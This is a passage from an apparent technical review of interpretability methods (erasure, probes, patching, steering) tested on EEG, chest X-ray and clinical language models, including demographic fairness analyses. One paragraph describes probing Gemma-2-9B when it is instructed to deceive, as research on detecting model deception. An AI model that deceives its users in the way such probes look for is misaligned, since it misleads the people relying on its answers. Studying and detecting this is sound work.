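where the columns of U are the directions in which the activation covaries with the feature. Like SAL, it ignores the correlations within the activation, so it may inflate the losses in the same way. The paper acknowledges the simplification and presents its results as evidence about this approximation only.

The researchers also asked how much of each model's performance the used features could explain. They trained a logistic regression on those features alone and calculated a closure ratio:

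closure = (score from used features − score from random numbers) / (model's score − score from random numbers)

The average was 79.3%. The table gives averages over the three models. Scores are AUROCs, except for sleep stages and seizure types, which use macro-F1. The last column shows the result of applying the same formula to the paper's reference classifier, which uses only the energy in five frequency bands.

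| Task | Units used (of 189) | Model's score | Score from used features | Closure ratio | Ratio for five band energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 137 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sleep stages | 158 | 0.783 | 0.748 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Seizure detection | 137 | 0.921 | 0.840 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Seizure types | 134 | 0.799 | 0.615 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Stress | 82 | 0.826 | 0.687 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

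The band energies have an average closure ratio of about 0.82, slightly higher than that of the features the audit selected. A high closure ratio shows that the features are sufficient for the task, but it is poor evidence that the model uses them, because the logistic regression is trained on the true labels, not the model's answers.

### A loss without use

The toy model shows how erasure can make an unused sign look used. Its head uses only the scanner mark h2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the effusion sign h1.

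The effusion sign has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the mark, so c = (1, 0.8). LEACE turns the activation (h1, h2) into (0, h2 − 0.8 h1). The head still takes the second number as its score, but that number has changed. Its covariance with the original score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and its variance is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.36, so the correlation between the two scores is

0.36 / √(1 × 0.36) = 0.6

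| Films | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, mark present | 450 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Effusion, mark absent | 50 | −1 | −1.8 |
| No effusion, mark present | 50 | 1 | 1.8 |
| No effusion, mark absent | 450 | −1 | −0.2 |

The AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81, although the model never used the sign. With a threshold at zero, the model's answer for every film stays the same, so an auditor who measured accuracy would see no effect. The simplified eraser only divides the new scores by 1.64, so the AUROC stays at 0.81. INLP lowers the AUROC to 0.5 because its first probe removes the effusion sign and its second, which predicts the disease from the mark, removes the mark too.

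The usual controls do not reveal this mistake. Suppose the activation has 198 more numbers, which are unrelated to the disease or the mark and ignored by the head. Erasing one random direction out of 200 then barely changes the score, as does applying an eraser fitted to shuffled labels, so the loss from the effusion eraser looks large by comparison. A linear probe refitted for effusion after the erasure performs at chance, as it should. Giving the effusion sign back also restores performance, because a retrained head can add 0.8 h1 to h2 − 0.8 h1 and recover the mark.

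The EEG audit is vulnerable to this error because many of its features are correlated, with groups of frequency features correlating above 0.8. Erasing one feature from such a group also removes part of the others. For LaBraM on seizure detection, all 63 features counted as used, and the median losses for the six families of features were all between 0.021 and 0.030. The model may rely on all six families about equally, or the erasures may have repeatedly damaged the same few signals. On seizure types, erasing any one of several features lowered LaBraM's score by about 0.529, from 0.700 to 0.171. A drop this large suggests that the erasure disabled the classifier instead of removing one feature from it. The 68.6% probably includes both features that the models use and others that merely correlate with them.

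He and colleagues proved a general version of this problem and studied it in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of the X-rays with a chest tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. With such a correlation, an eraser that equalises the mean activations of X-rays with and without a tube either destroys the linear signal of the disease or leaves information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A drop in pneumothorax detection after erasing information about the tube is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on it.

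They propose calculating the covariances separately for each diagnosis and erasing only those. The same idea works in the toy model if the auditor has recorded which films have the scanner mark. Among films with the mark, and among films without it, the effusion sign covaries only with h1. Erasing that direction leaves the head's score unchanged, which correctly shows that the sign is unused. However, the auditor has to know about the correlated cue in advance.

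### Use without a loss

Erasure can also miss information that a model uses, because a linear eraser can leave it in a nonlinear form. After LEACE, the toy model's films with an effusion have scores of 0.2 and −1.8, and those without have scores of 1.8 and −0.2. The scores average zero across the films in each group, so a fitted linear probe learns nothing. The four values still identify every effusion, though, and a later layer that can respond to ranges of values could use them. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can remove every nonlinear trace without destroying other information, unless the auditor knows in detail how the data arose.

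Redundant copies cause a similar problem. If an activation stores the effusion sign twice and the auditor removes only the direction that one probe found, the head can use the other copy. INLP and LEACE would remove both copies from the activation they edit, but not a copy elsewhere in the network. If an auditor erases information about a nodule from a vision transformer's summary activation at a middle layer, the next layer can copy it back from the unedited patch activations.

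Elazar and colleagues measured this kind of recovery by erasing part of speech at one layer of BERT and training new probes on the layers after it. The later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the erasure was at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was further on. Later layers may have recovered some of the information from the special tokens that BERT adds to each sentence, which the researchers did not edit. Erasing a property at every layer in turn, as Belrose and colleagues did, makes recovery harder. The EEG researchers edited one layer per feature, so some of their 199 encoded-only features may actually have been used.

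They also chose that layer by probe score, but the layer where a probe does best is not always the one that most affects the output. In BERT, for example, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11, while linear probes for part of speech do best at earlier layers.

### Comparing probes with interventions in other models

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, examined the choice of layer in a vision transformer that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. They used activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. With a source image s, a target image t and a layer l, the procedure is:

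1. Run the model on both images and save the activations.
2. Run the target again, but at layer l replace the activation of one patch i: h(t, i) ← h(s, i).
3. Let the model finish, and check whether its answer moves towards the answer for the source.

Patching doesn't require the auditor to estimate a direction, and the inserted values come from a real input. But it copies everything the patch activation contains, so an effect shows that the activation matters without showing which information in it caused the effect.

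In one test, the source image had two shapes and the target had one. The researchers copied the activation of a shape that appeared in both images from the source to the target. At the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although probes at those layers could barely decode the total count from the shapes' patches. At the final layers, probes decoded the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations had no effect. A probe could also decode the count from the summary activation by the middle layers, but copying that activation changed the answer only at the last layers.

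Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the patches to the summary, so later layers overwrite any early change to the summary. In images with more shapes, replacing the patch activations often raised the count without restoring the right total. Those activations may have carried a partial count, which a probe for the exact total would miss. The study covered one model and 20 pairs of artificial images.

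In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence within a single probe. The probe predicts whether the language model Gemma-2-9B will answer "True" or "False" to a factual statement when instructed to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked these directions by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's answer. The top 100 in each ranking had only 12 directions in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

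The researchers then removed 16 directions at a time. Removing 16 near the top of both lists reversed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such directions reversed 27%. Removing 16 that only the probe weighted heavily reversed 6%, and removing 16 random ones reversed 1%. Part of the gap between the shared directions and the others comes from how they were selected, because the shared directions had already scored highly for their influence on the answer. When the researchers chose the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers reversed for the shared directions and 8.5% for the probe's own. The probe's weights were only a weak guide to which directions affected the answers.

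*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from readability and use. It tests whether the language model Mistral-7B represents demographic groups internally in a way that matches how their opinions differ in real surveys. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their survey answers and the distance between the model's activations for them. At the best locations in the model, the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was as high as 0.63, after correcting for the search over a thousand locations. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

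Robbani then patched activations from one group's prompt into another's, layer by layer, for six combinations of attributes. Race combined with political ideology showed the clearest effect, at layer 11 (p = 0.002), but its internal arrangement was among the least accurate, with a correlation of 0.30. Age combined with party had the most accurate arrangement, at 0.63, but no effect that survived correction for multiple tests. With only six combinations, the study has little power to rule out a relationship between accuracy and use, and Robbani ran the patching only on Mistral. Patching a single component whose arrangement matched the surveys well overall had the most consistent effect. For race combined with religion, patching this component moved the predictions slightly away from the target group's real answers on average, and it did worse than patching random components in all 12 pairs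 of groups.

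## Patient age, sex and race in image models

Neural networks can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally cannot do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.91–0.99 on X-rays, 0.87–0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Performance remained high on datasets not used for training.

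The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnostic labels with 0.61 at most. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The signal is also spread over the whole image, so a developer can't crop it out like a scanner mark. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough for almost the same performance, and networks still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

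Results may differ for other kinds of image. Duffy and colleagues predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound, but their race predictions were less accurate and transferred poorly between institutions (*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, 2022). They suspect that their networks inferred race from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

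Gichoya and colleagues trained most of their networks to recognise race, so their results mainly show that medical images contain information about race. They also found that a probe could predict race from the internal features of a network trained only to detect disease, and they warned of an enormous risk for all models used in medical imaging. Their work left open whether disease classifiers use this information.

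### Matched patients, joint training and model inspection

Glocker, Jones and colleagues studied that question in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), using two large American chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They focused on two of the labels their classifiers predicted, pleural effusion and "no finding", which means the X-ray shows no disease. A false positive for "no finding" occurs when the model classifies an ill patient as healthy, an error known as underdiagnosis.

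They first showed that a race probe reveals little. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the others on CheXpert with four frozen networks of the same design.

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
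| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race about as well from the network trained on photographs as from the disease classifier, so its success does not show that the classifier learned to recognise race from being trained to detect disease.

Glocker and colleagues then tried three other methods, one of which was to resample the test set. Black patients in CheXpert were on average 5–8 years younger than White and Asian patients, and 33% of their films showed an effusion, compared with 41% for White patients. Such differences can shift a group's error rates even if the model does not use race. The researchers therefore drew test films at random, with replacement, so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and the same prevalence of disease.

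With one threshold for all patients, the CheXpert classifier called 23% of ill Black patients healthy before resampling, compared with 20% of ill White and Asian patients. On the resampled films, it called 20% of ill patients healthy in all three groups. The mix of patients therefore seems to explain that difference, but it does not explain the difference for effusion, where sensitivity was 71% for Black patients and 77% for White patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards.

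The researchers also used multitask learning, training a network with three heads, for disease, sex and race. They reasoned that explicit training on race should affect disease detection if the tasks are related, but disease detection hardly changed. A probe read race less accurately from an ordinary classifier than from the three-headed network, with an average AUROC about 0.17 lower. This is evidence against another explanation for the result, that the ordinary classifier had already extracted all the race information it needed, because the probe should then have performed about equally well on both.

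The researchers inspected the models with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the ordinary classifier, the main direction separated films with disease from films without, and plots showed no obvious pattern for sex or race. In the three-headed network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. The disease head could therefore use the second direction without picking up much about race.

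Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the classifiers use race, which is weaker than finding that they don't. Weak relationships may not be visible in plots, and statistical tests on the resampled films showed that effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients. None of the three methods changes the race information inside a trained classifier and measures the effect on its output. The remaining gap for effusion could come from the use of race, the small number of Black patients in training, or wrong labels. If doctors misdiagnose one group more often, resampling cannot correct the resulting label errors.

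The result may also not hold for other models. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), a follow-up by Glocker and colleagues, compared a chest X-ray foundation model with a conventionally trained network. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), the activations differed more between racial groups in the foundation model.

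### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues designed a test that does change how much a network encodes about the patient. For age and effusion, it has six steps:

1. Add a second head to the network, which predicts age from the same activation that the disease head uses.
2. Multiply the age head's gradient, the weight adjustment that would reduce its error, by a scaling factor before it reaches the feature extractor. A positive factor makes the extractor encode age more strongly. A negative factor reverses the adjustment, so training removes age information. A factor of zero gives an ordinary disease classifier.
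3. Train five networks from different random seeds at each of 25 scaling factors, which gives 125 networks.
4. Fit a linear probe for age to each network, and record its average error in years.
5. Measure how much each network's performance varies with age.
6. Discard networks whose AUROC for the disease is below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness.

A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. If age information causes the unfairness, networks that encode more of it should be less fair, but there should be no such pattern if the encoding is incidental.

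For step 5, the researchers used a measure called separation. They fitted one logistic regression of the network's yes-or-no answer on age for patients with an effusion, and another for patients without. If the two slopes are β₁ and β₀, then

separation = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

A value of zero means that neither sensitivity nor specificity rises or falls steadily with age. Brown and colleagues interpret a value of 0.01 as a change in performance of about 10.5% per decade, since e^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105. Strictly, the 10.5% is a change in the odds of a positive answer.

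The test requires networks that vary widely in how well they encode age, and the scaling produced them. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age. The errors of the 125 networks covered most of the range between these two values.

The researchers ran the effusion test on the original data, on the biased version with the 11.2-year age difference, and on a balanced version made by removing films to eliminate the difference. They also tested an acne classifier on skin images and a cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) classifier with race as the attribute.

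| Task | Attribute | Measure of encoding | Rank correlation with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | Error in years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | Error in years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | Error in years | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | Age | Error in years | −0.177 | 0.075 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | AUROC | 0.469 | below 0.001 |

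The signs differ because age error falls as the network encodes more about age, while AUROC for race rises as it encodes more about race. A shortcut therefore produces a negative correlation for age and a positive one for race. More encoding goes with less fairness in the results for effusion, on both the original and the biased data, and in those for cardiomegaly.

A probe could not have replaced this test, because some fair and unfair networks encoded age about equally well. Brown and colleagues selected networks trained on balanced and biased data whose error in predicting age was between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 for the networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data, or about 1.6% and 47% per decade.

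How much performance fell when the information was removed also varied. On the biased effusion data, reversing the age gradient roughly halved the separation but slightly lowered overall performance. For cardiomegaly, some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary classifier and just as accurate.

For acne, changing the network's encoding of age did not reliably change its fairness, even though the conditions for a shortcut all seemed to be present. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions, the network encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive for older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes of such unfairness, such as a condition that looks different in some patients, too few examples from those patients, or poorer labels. However, the correlation for acne (−0.177) is not much weaker than the one they count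 as a shortcut in the original effusion data (−0.224), so the acne result is better read as a failure to detect a shortcut than as proof that there is none.

The researchers acknowledge that the correlation also does not measure how much harm a shortcut does. The test trains 125 new networks, so it examines a training procedure and its data, and an outside auditor who has only the finished product cannot run it.

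### Erasing age, sex and race

Concept erasure works on frozen activations, so it doesn't require retraining the whole network. One method, LEACE, equalises the mean activation of every group. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from the embeddings of CheXpert films. They then trained small neural networks as new heads and measured underdiagnosis, which is how often the heads classified ill patients as healthy. The table shows how much higher this rate was in two age groups than among patients aged 60 to 80, the largest group.

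| Encoder | Age group | Gap before erasure | Gap after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| BiomedCLIP | 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| RAD-DINO | Under 40 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| RAD-DINO | 40 to 60 | 0.069 | 0.051 |

After the erasure, the AUROC for disease fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. For patients aged 80 and over, BiomedCLIP's gap changed from −0.027 to +0.035, meaning that its heads underdiagnosed them slightly less often than the reference group before the erasure and slightly more often afterwards. Erasure therefore reduced younger patients' disadvantage but created a small one for the oldest. The gap between Black and White patients also appeared to shrink with BiomedCLIP, from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for the change included zero.

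The erasure was far from complete. A nonlinear probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's edited activations with an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.998 before. For age, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.692 on RAD-DINO and from 0.820 to 0.561 on BiomedCLIP. The larger drop may be why fairness changed more with BiomedCLIP. The new heads were also nonlinear, so they could have used the remaining information.

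The experiment has several other limitations. The confidence intervals rest on only three training runs. On a second collection of X-rays, the gaps between age groups followed a different pattern even without erasure. Askari and Golnari did not analyse how often the heads missed individual diseases or report how often the heads flagged disease in healthy patients, so the total effect on each age group is unclear.

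Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined many more attributes in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, but reached a less encouraging conclusion about fairness. They used 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, six frozen models, ten findings and 24 patient attributes, including 20 other illnesses from the patients' records. For each combination of model, finding and attribute, they predicted the embedding from the attribute with a linear regression, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new linear classifier on the remainder. They measured linear use as the resulting fall in AUROC.

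| Attribute | How well a probe reads it | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Age | 55.5% of variance explained | 0.012 |

The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without an attribute, was a better guide to how much removing the attribute mattered than how well the model encoded it, which was a poor guide. The absolute value of the odds ratio's logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in the fall in AUROC. This makes clinical sense, since heart failure causes fluid in the chest and an enlarged heart, while sex is only weakly related to most of the ten findings. A large fall therefore need not indicate a shortcut, because removing information about heart failure also removes some of the visible evidence for the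 findings.

The small figures for sex and race do not prove that the original classifiers ignored these attributes. The fall in AUROC measures how much an attribute helps to rank patients at one hospital when a new classifier can compensate with other information. A classifier could score one racial group consistently too low and still lose very little overall AUROC when the researchers remove race.

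A similar problem affects Kim and colleagues' fairness result. The AUROC for a finding differed by an average of 0.071 between the best and worst of four racial groups, and removing race only reduced this gap to 0.070. They infer that the gap doesn't arise from a linear use of race. But for a categorical attribute, their method subtracts almost exactly the group's mean activation from every member. With a linear classifier, this shifts all scores within a group by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Each group's AUROC can then change only if retraining the classifier alters it, so the gap was almost bound to stay nearly the same.

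Such a shift does change error rates at a fixed threshold, which Askari and Golnari measured. The two studies can both be right, because erasing an attribute may change how often a model misses disease in a group without improving its ability to distinguish ill from healthy patients within that group.

### Whether models should encode less

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), makes the best-known empirical case for reducing how strongly models encode demographic attributes. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, attribute, training method and settings, and checked their main findings on skin and eye images. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly differed more between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation between encoding strength and this difference was 0.82 for age in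 the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in the effusion task, and 0.59 for sex in the pneumothorax task. They conclude that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts.

These correlations are weaker evidence of use than shortcut testing. The networks differed in their general training settings, and a setting that makes a network encode age better may make it less fair for an unrelated reason. Yang and colleagues also measured the gaps on ordinary test sets, without matching the groups as Glocker and colleagues did, so differences between the patients probably account for some of them.

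Several training methods closed the gaps on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUROC, but the resulting networks were not always fair at other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on outside data. The researchers then compared rules for choosing a network when only the original hospital's data is available, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the one that was fairest on the original hospital's data. Among the training methods, DANN, which uses reversed gradients to remove group information, had the smallest average gap.

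The p-value for this comparison of selection rules is about 10⁻⁹³, which is too small to come from 42 pairs of values. The researchers probably applied the test to their 1,000 resampled averages, which would greatly overstate the certainty. The direction of the result may well be right, but checking it requires a test that treats the 42 combinations as the sample.

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argued that a model can be fair while encoding these attributes, and unfair without encoding them. They begin with the strictest requirement, that activations have the same distribution in every group, so that no probe can predict a patient's group better than chance. The model must then flag the same share of patients in every group. If 5% of younger patients and 20% of older patients have an effusion,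 and the model flags a share q of each group, its error rates in the two groups are at least |q − 0.05| and |q − 0.20|, which add up to at least 0.15 for any q. A perfect classifier would flag 5% of younger patients and 20% of older patients, so its outputs alone would reveal some information about age.

A weaker requirement is that activations have the same distribution across age groups among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for differences in prevalence, but not for differences in how the disease appears. If older patients tend to have larger effusions, the feature extractor can only meet this requirement by giving a medium-sized effusion in a young patient similar activations to a large one in an old patient. Two patients with the same amount of fluid would then get different activations because of their ages. A probe for age would fail among patients with an effusion, even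 though the extractor used age to produce their activations.

Petersen and colleagues add that such equality holds only for the dataset used to measure it and may disappear at another hospital. They also see a possible benefit in encoding, because a network that forms its own continuous representation of sex or ancestry could serve patients who fit none of the usual categories better than one that sorts everyone into a few groups.

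Much of the disagreement disappears when removing all the information is distinguished from removing some of it. Petersen and colleagues argue against strict invariance, which would remove all of it. They accept that milder methods may help if developers tune them to limit the damage, and they recommend the approach of Brown and colleagues for preventing demographic shortcuts. Yang and colleagues chose among networks that performed well overall but encoded an attribute to different degrees. They agree that encoding does not prove use, and that a model should rely on an attribute to the extent that it causes the disease. The results on biased and balanced data suggest that reducing the information will help when the network uses a correlation in the training data that does not hold for its future patients.

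The practical advice still differs. Yang and colleagues would use weak encoding of age, sex and race as a guide when choosing a model for new hospitals, while Petersen and colleagues would measure its performance in each patient group directly. Two smaller studies give some reason for caution about relying on weak encoding. Sutariya and Petersen trained disease classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on three versions of the X-rays in CheXpert.

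| Version of the film | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Average difference in disease AUROC between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything but the lung area masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping slightly reduced both the encoding of race and the difference in performance between races, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Masking reduced the encoding most, but it made diagnosis worse and left the difference between races as large as before.

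In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) reduced a chest X-ray network's performance differences between sex, age and race groups by replacing only its head. They froze the feature extractor, and a probe could predict sex, age and race from its activations with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. Since the extractor stayed the same, the improvement must have come from how the new head used those activations. The size of the remaining differences is hard to interpret because the performance measure depends on how common a disease is in each group.

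Better experiments could show whether low encoding predicts fairness at new hospitals, but each hospital would still have to decide which kind of fairness it wants. Yang and colleagues looked for equal error rates, and found that networks with smaller gaps in error rates for "no finding" had larger gaps in calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. The two conflict because prevalence differs between groups. In the earlier example, a faint shadow is four times as common in films with an effusion as in films without one, and a patient with the shadow has a 17% risk in the younger group and a 50% risk in the older one. A calibrated model given only the shadow and the patient's age outputs those risks. If the hospital acts on any risk above 30%, it will find the older patients whose effusion casts the shadow and miss every younger patient with an effusion. Giving the shadow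 the same score at every age would equalise the error rates, but the score would then overstate the risk for younger patients, understate it for older ones, or both.

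## Steering internal signals to test and correct clinical answers

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while the model runs, to shift its output in a particular way. As a test, researchers can add the direction for a disease. If the diagnosis changes as expected, the model may use the information encoded in that direction. Some researchers also hope to use steering to correct models that encode a sign of disease but still give the wrong answer.

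### The procedure and its controls

The auditor chooses a layer and a direction d, usually the difference-of-means direction scaled to length 1. During the run, the auditor replaces each activation h at that layer with

h + α s d

where s is the average length of an activation there and α is the strength. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, which is a drastic change. A negative α pushes the other way.

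If only a linear head follows the edited layer, the edit adds the same amount to every patient's score. Steering then has the same effect as lowering the threshold: it finds more cases, raises more false alarms and leaves the AUROC unchanged. A deeper network may respond differently to different patients, but the auditor still has to show that steering did more than make the model readier to report disease. Four controls help:

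- Push along random directions of the same length, since any large disturbance can change answers.
- Push both ways. Adding the direction should raise the finding's score, and subtracting it should lower the score.
- Try several strengths, and check that the model still produces coherent text.
- Count the correct answers that steering spoils, including new false alarms in patients without the disease.

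A direction can pass all four checks and still be misleading. In the toy model, the difference-of-means direction for effusion points partly towards the scanner mark, which is the only thing the head uses. Scaled to length 1, the direction has a component of 0.78 along the effusion sign and 0.62 along the mark. A film without the mark has a score of −1, so adding 1.6 times this direction changes the answer to "effusion". If the activation also holds 198 unrelated numbers, a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.07 along the mark, and would need a strength of about 14 to change the answer. The effusion direction therefore beats the random control, works both ways and has an effect that grows steadily with strength, even though the head does not use the effusion sign.

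### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct language models that miss urgent problems in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as a severe allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. A physician invented 200 of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The models answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

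Before steering, the general-purpose model Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases. The second model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. It detected 51 hazards (35%) but also flagged 30% of the benign cases, so its answers were barely better than chance.

The researchers tried four methods:

1. In Steerling, they overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. They tested this on the physician-written cases.
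2. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and found that 3,695 of its learned directions, or features, were associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards.
3. At layer 22 of Qwen, they added the difference between the mean activations of detected and missed hazards. They call this activation patching, although it adds a direction instead of copying an activation from another run.
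4. At layer 23, they added a direction calculated in the same way, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

In the last two methods, the strength is simply the length of the added vector.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high normal level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
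| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features for hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Random autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
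| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Only the last two methods helped, and only at high strength. At a strength of 5, the layer 23 direction had a net gain of 10, while a random direction had a net loss of 6, which suggests that the direction itself mattered. The researchers ran out of computing time for the random control at a strength of 10, so their best result has no direct comparison.

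They also do not report how many of the 256 benign cases steering turned into false alarms. Without that number, we can't tell whether steering towards "detected" helped Qwen recognise hazards or only made it more likely to recommend urgent care, which could by itself explain the 15 additional hazards it caught. The researchers also calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards they then tried to correct, which may make the result look better than it is.

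The failures are also less informative than they look. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the autoencoder edit. But none of their three conditions, including one at double strength and one with random features, changed any answer. Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's imperfect copy usually disturbs a model at least slightly, so the edit may never have taken effect. Comparing the next layer's activations with and without the edit would show whether it did.

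At a strength of 1, steering along either of the two hazard directions or the random one gained and lost between 5 and 7 answers. This may be because Qwen chose its words differently in the steering runs. The researchers sorted the hazards into 65 detected and 79 missed using a run in which the model sampled its words at random, but they turned sampling off when steering at layers 22 and 23, so some answers would have changed even without steering.

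Random sampling might also explain the Steerling results. If the model had drawn each answer again, with the same 36% chance of flagging a physician-written hazard, it would have corrected about 30 of the 85 missed hazards and lost about 30 of the 47 detections. With the random concepts, it corrected 26 and lost 29.

### The gap between the probe and the answers

Basu and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen's activations to separate hazards from benign cases, and the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted the sensitivity of Qwen's answers (0.451) from this AUROC and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour.

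Subtracting sensitivity from AUROC has no clear meaning, because sensitivity depends on a threshold and ignores the benign cases, while AUROC does neither. A model that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 1 and, by this calculation, no gap.

Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. AUROC does too, since for yes-or-no answers it is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
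|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Flagging every physician-written case | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Probe | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The gap is 26 points in accuracy and 33 in AUROC. The sensitivity gap may be as large as Basu and colleagues say. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the probe would detect about 97% of hazards at Qwen's specificity.

The middle row of the table is a more serious problem. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that recognised only invented cases, perhaps from their style, and flagged all of them would have

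sensitivity = 132 / 144 = 0.917

specificity = 188 / 256 = 0.734

AUROC = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 = 0.826

Such a probe would contain no medical knowledge and would still score higher than Qwen's answers. Basu and colleagues break down the models' answers by source, but not the probe's scores.

The pooled result does limit how much of the probe's success the source can explain. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked roughly 680 of them wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in 132 × 68 = 8,976 pairs. Even if all the errors were among these, the AUROC within the physician's cases would be about 0.92, so the probe must have detected more than the source. The real messages contain only 2,256 pairs, so by the same reasoning their AUROC could be as low as 0.70.

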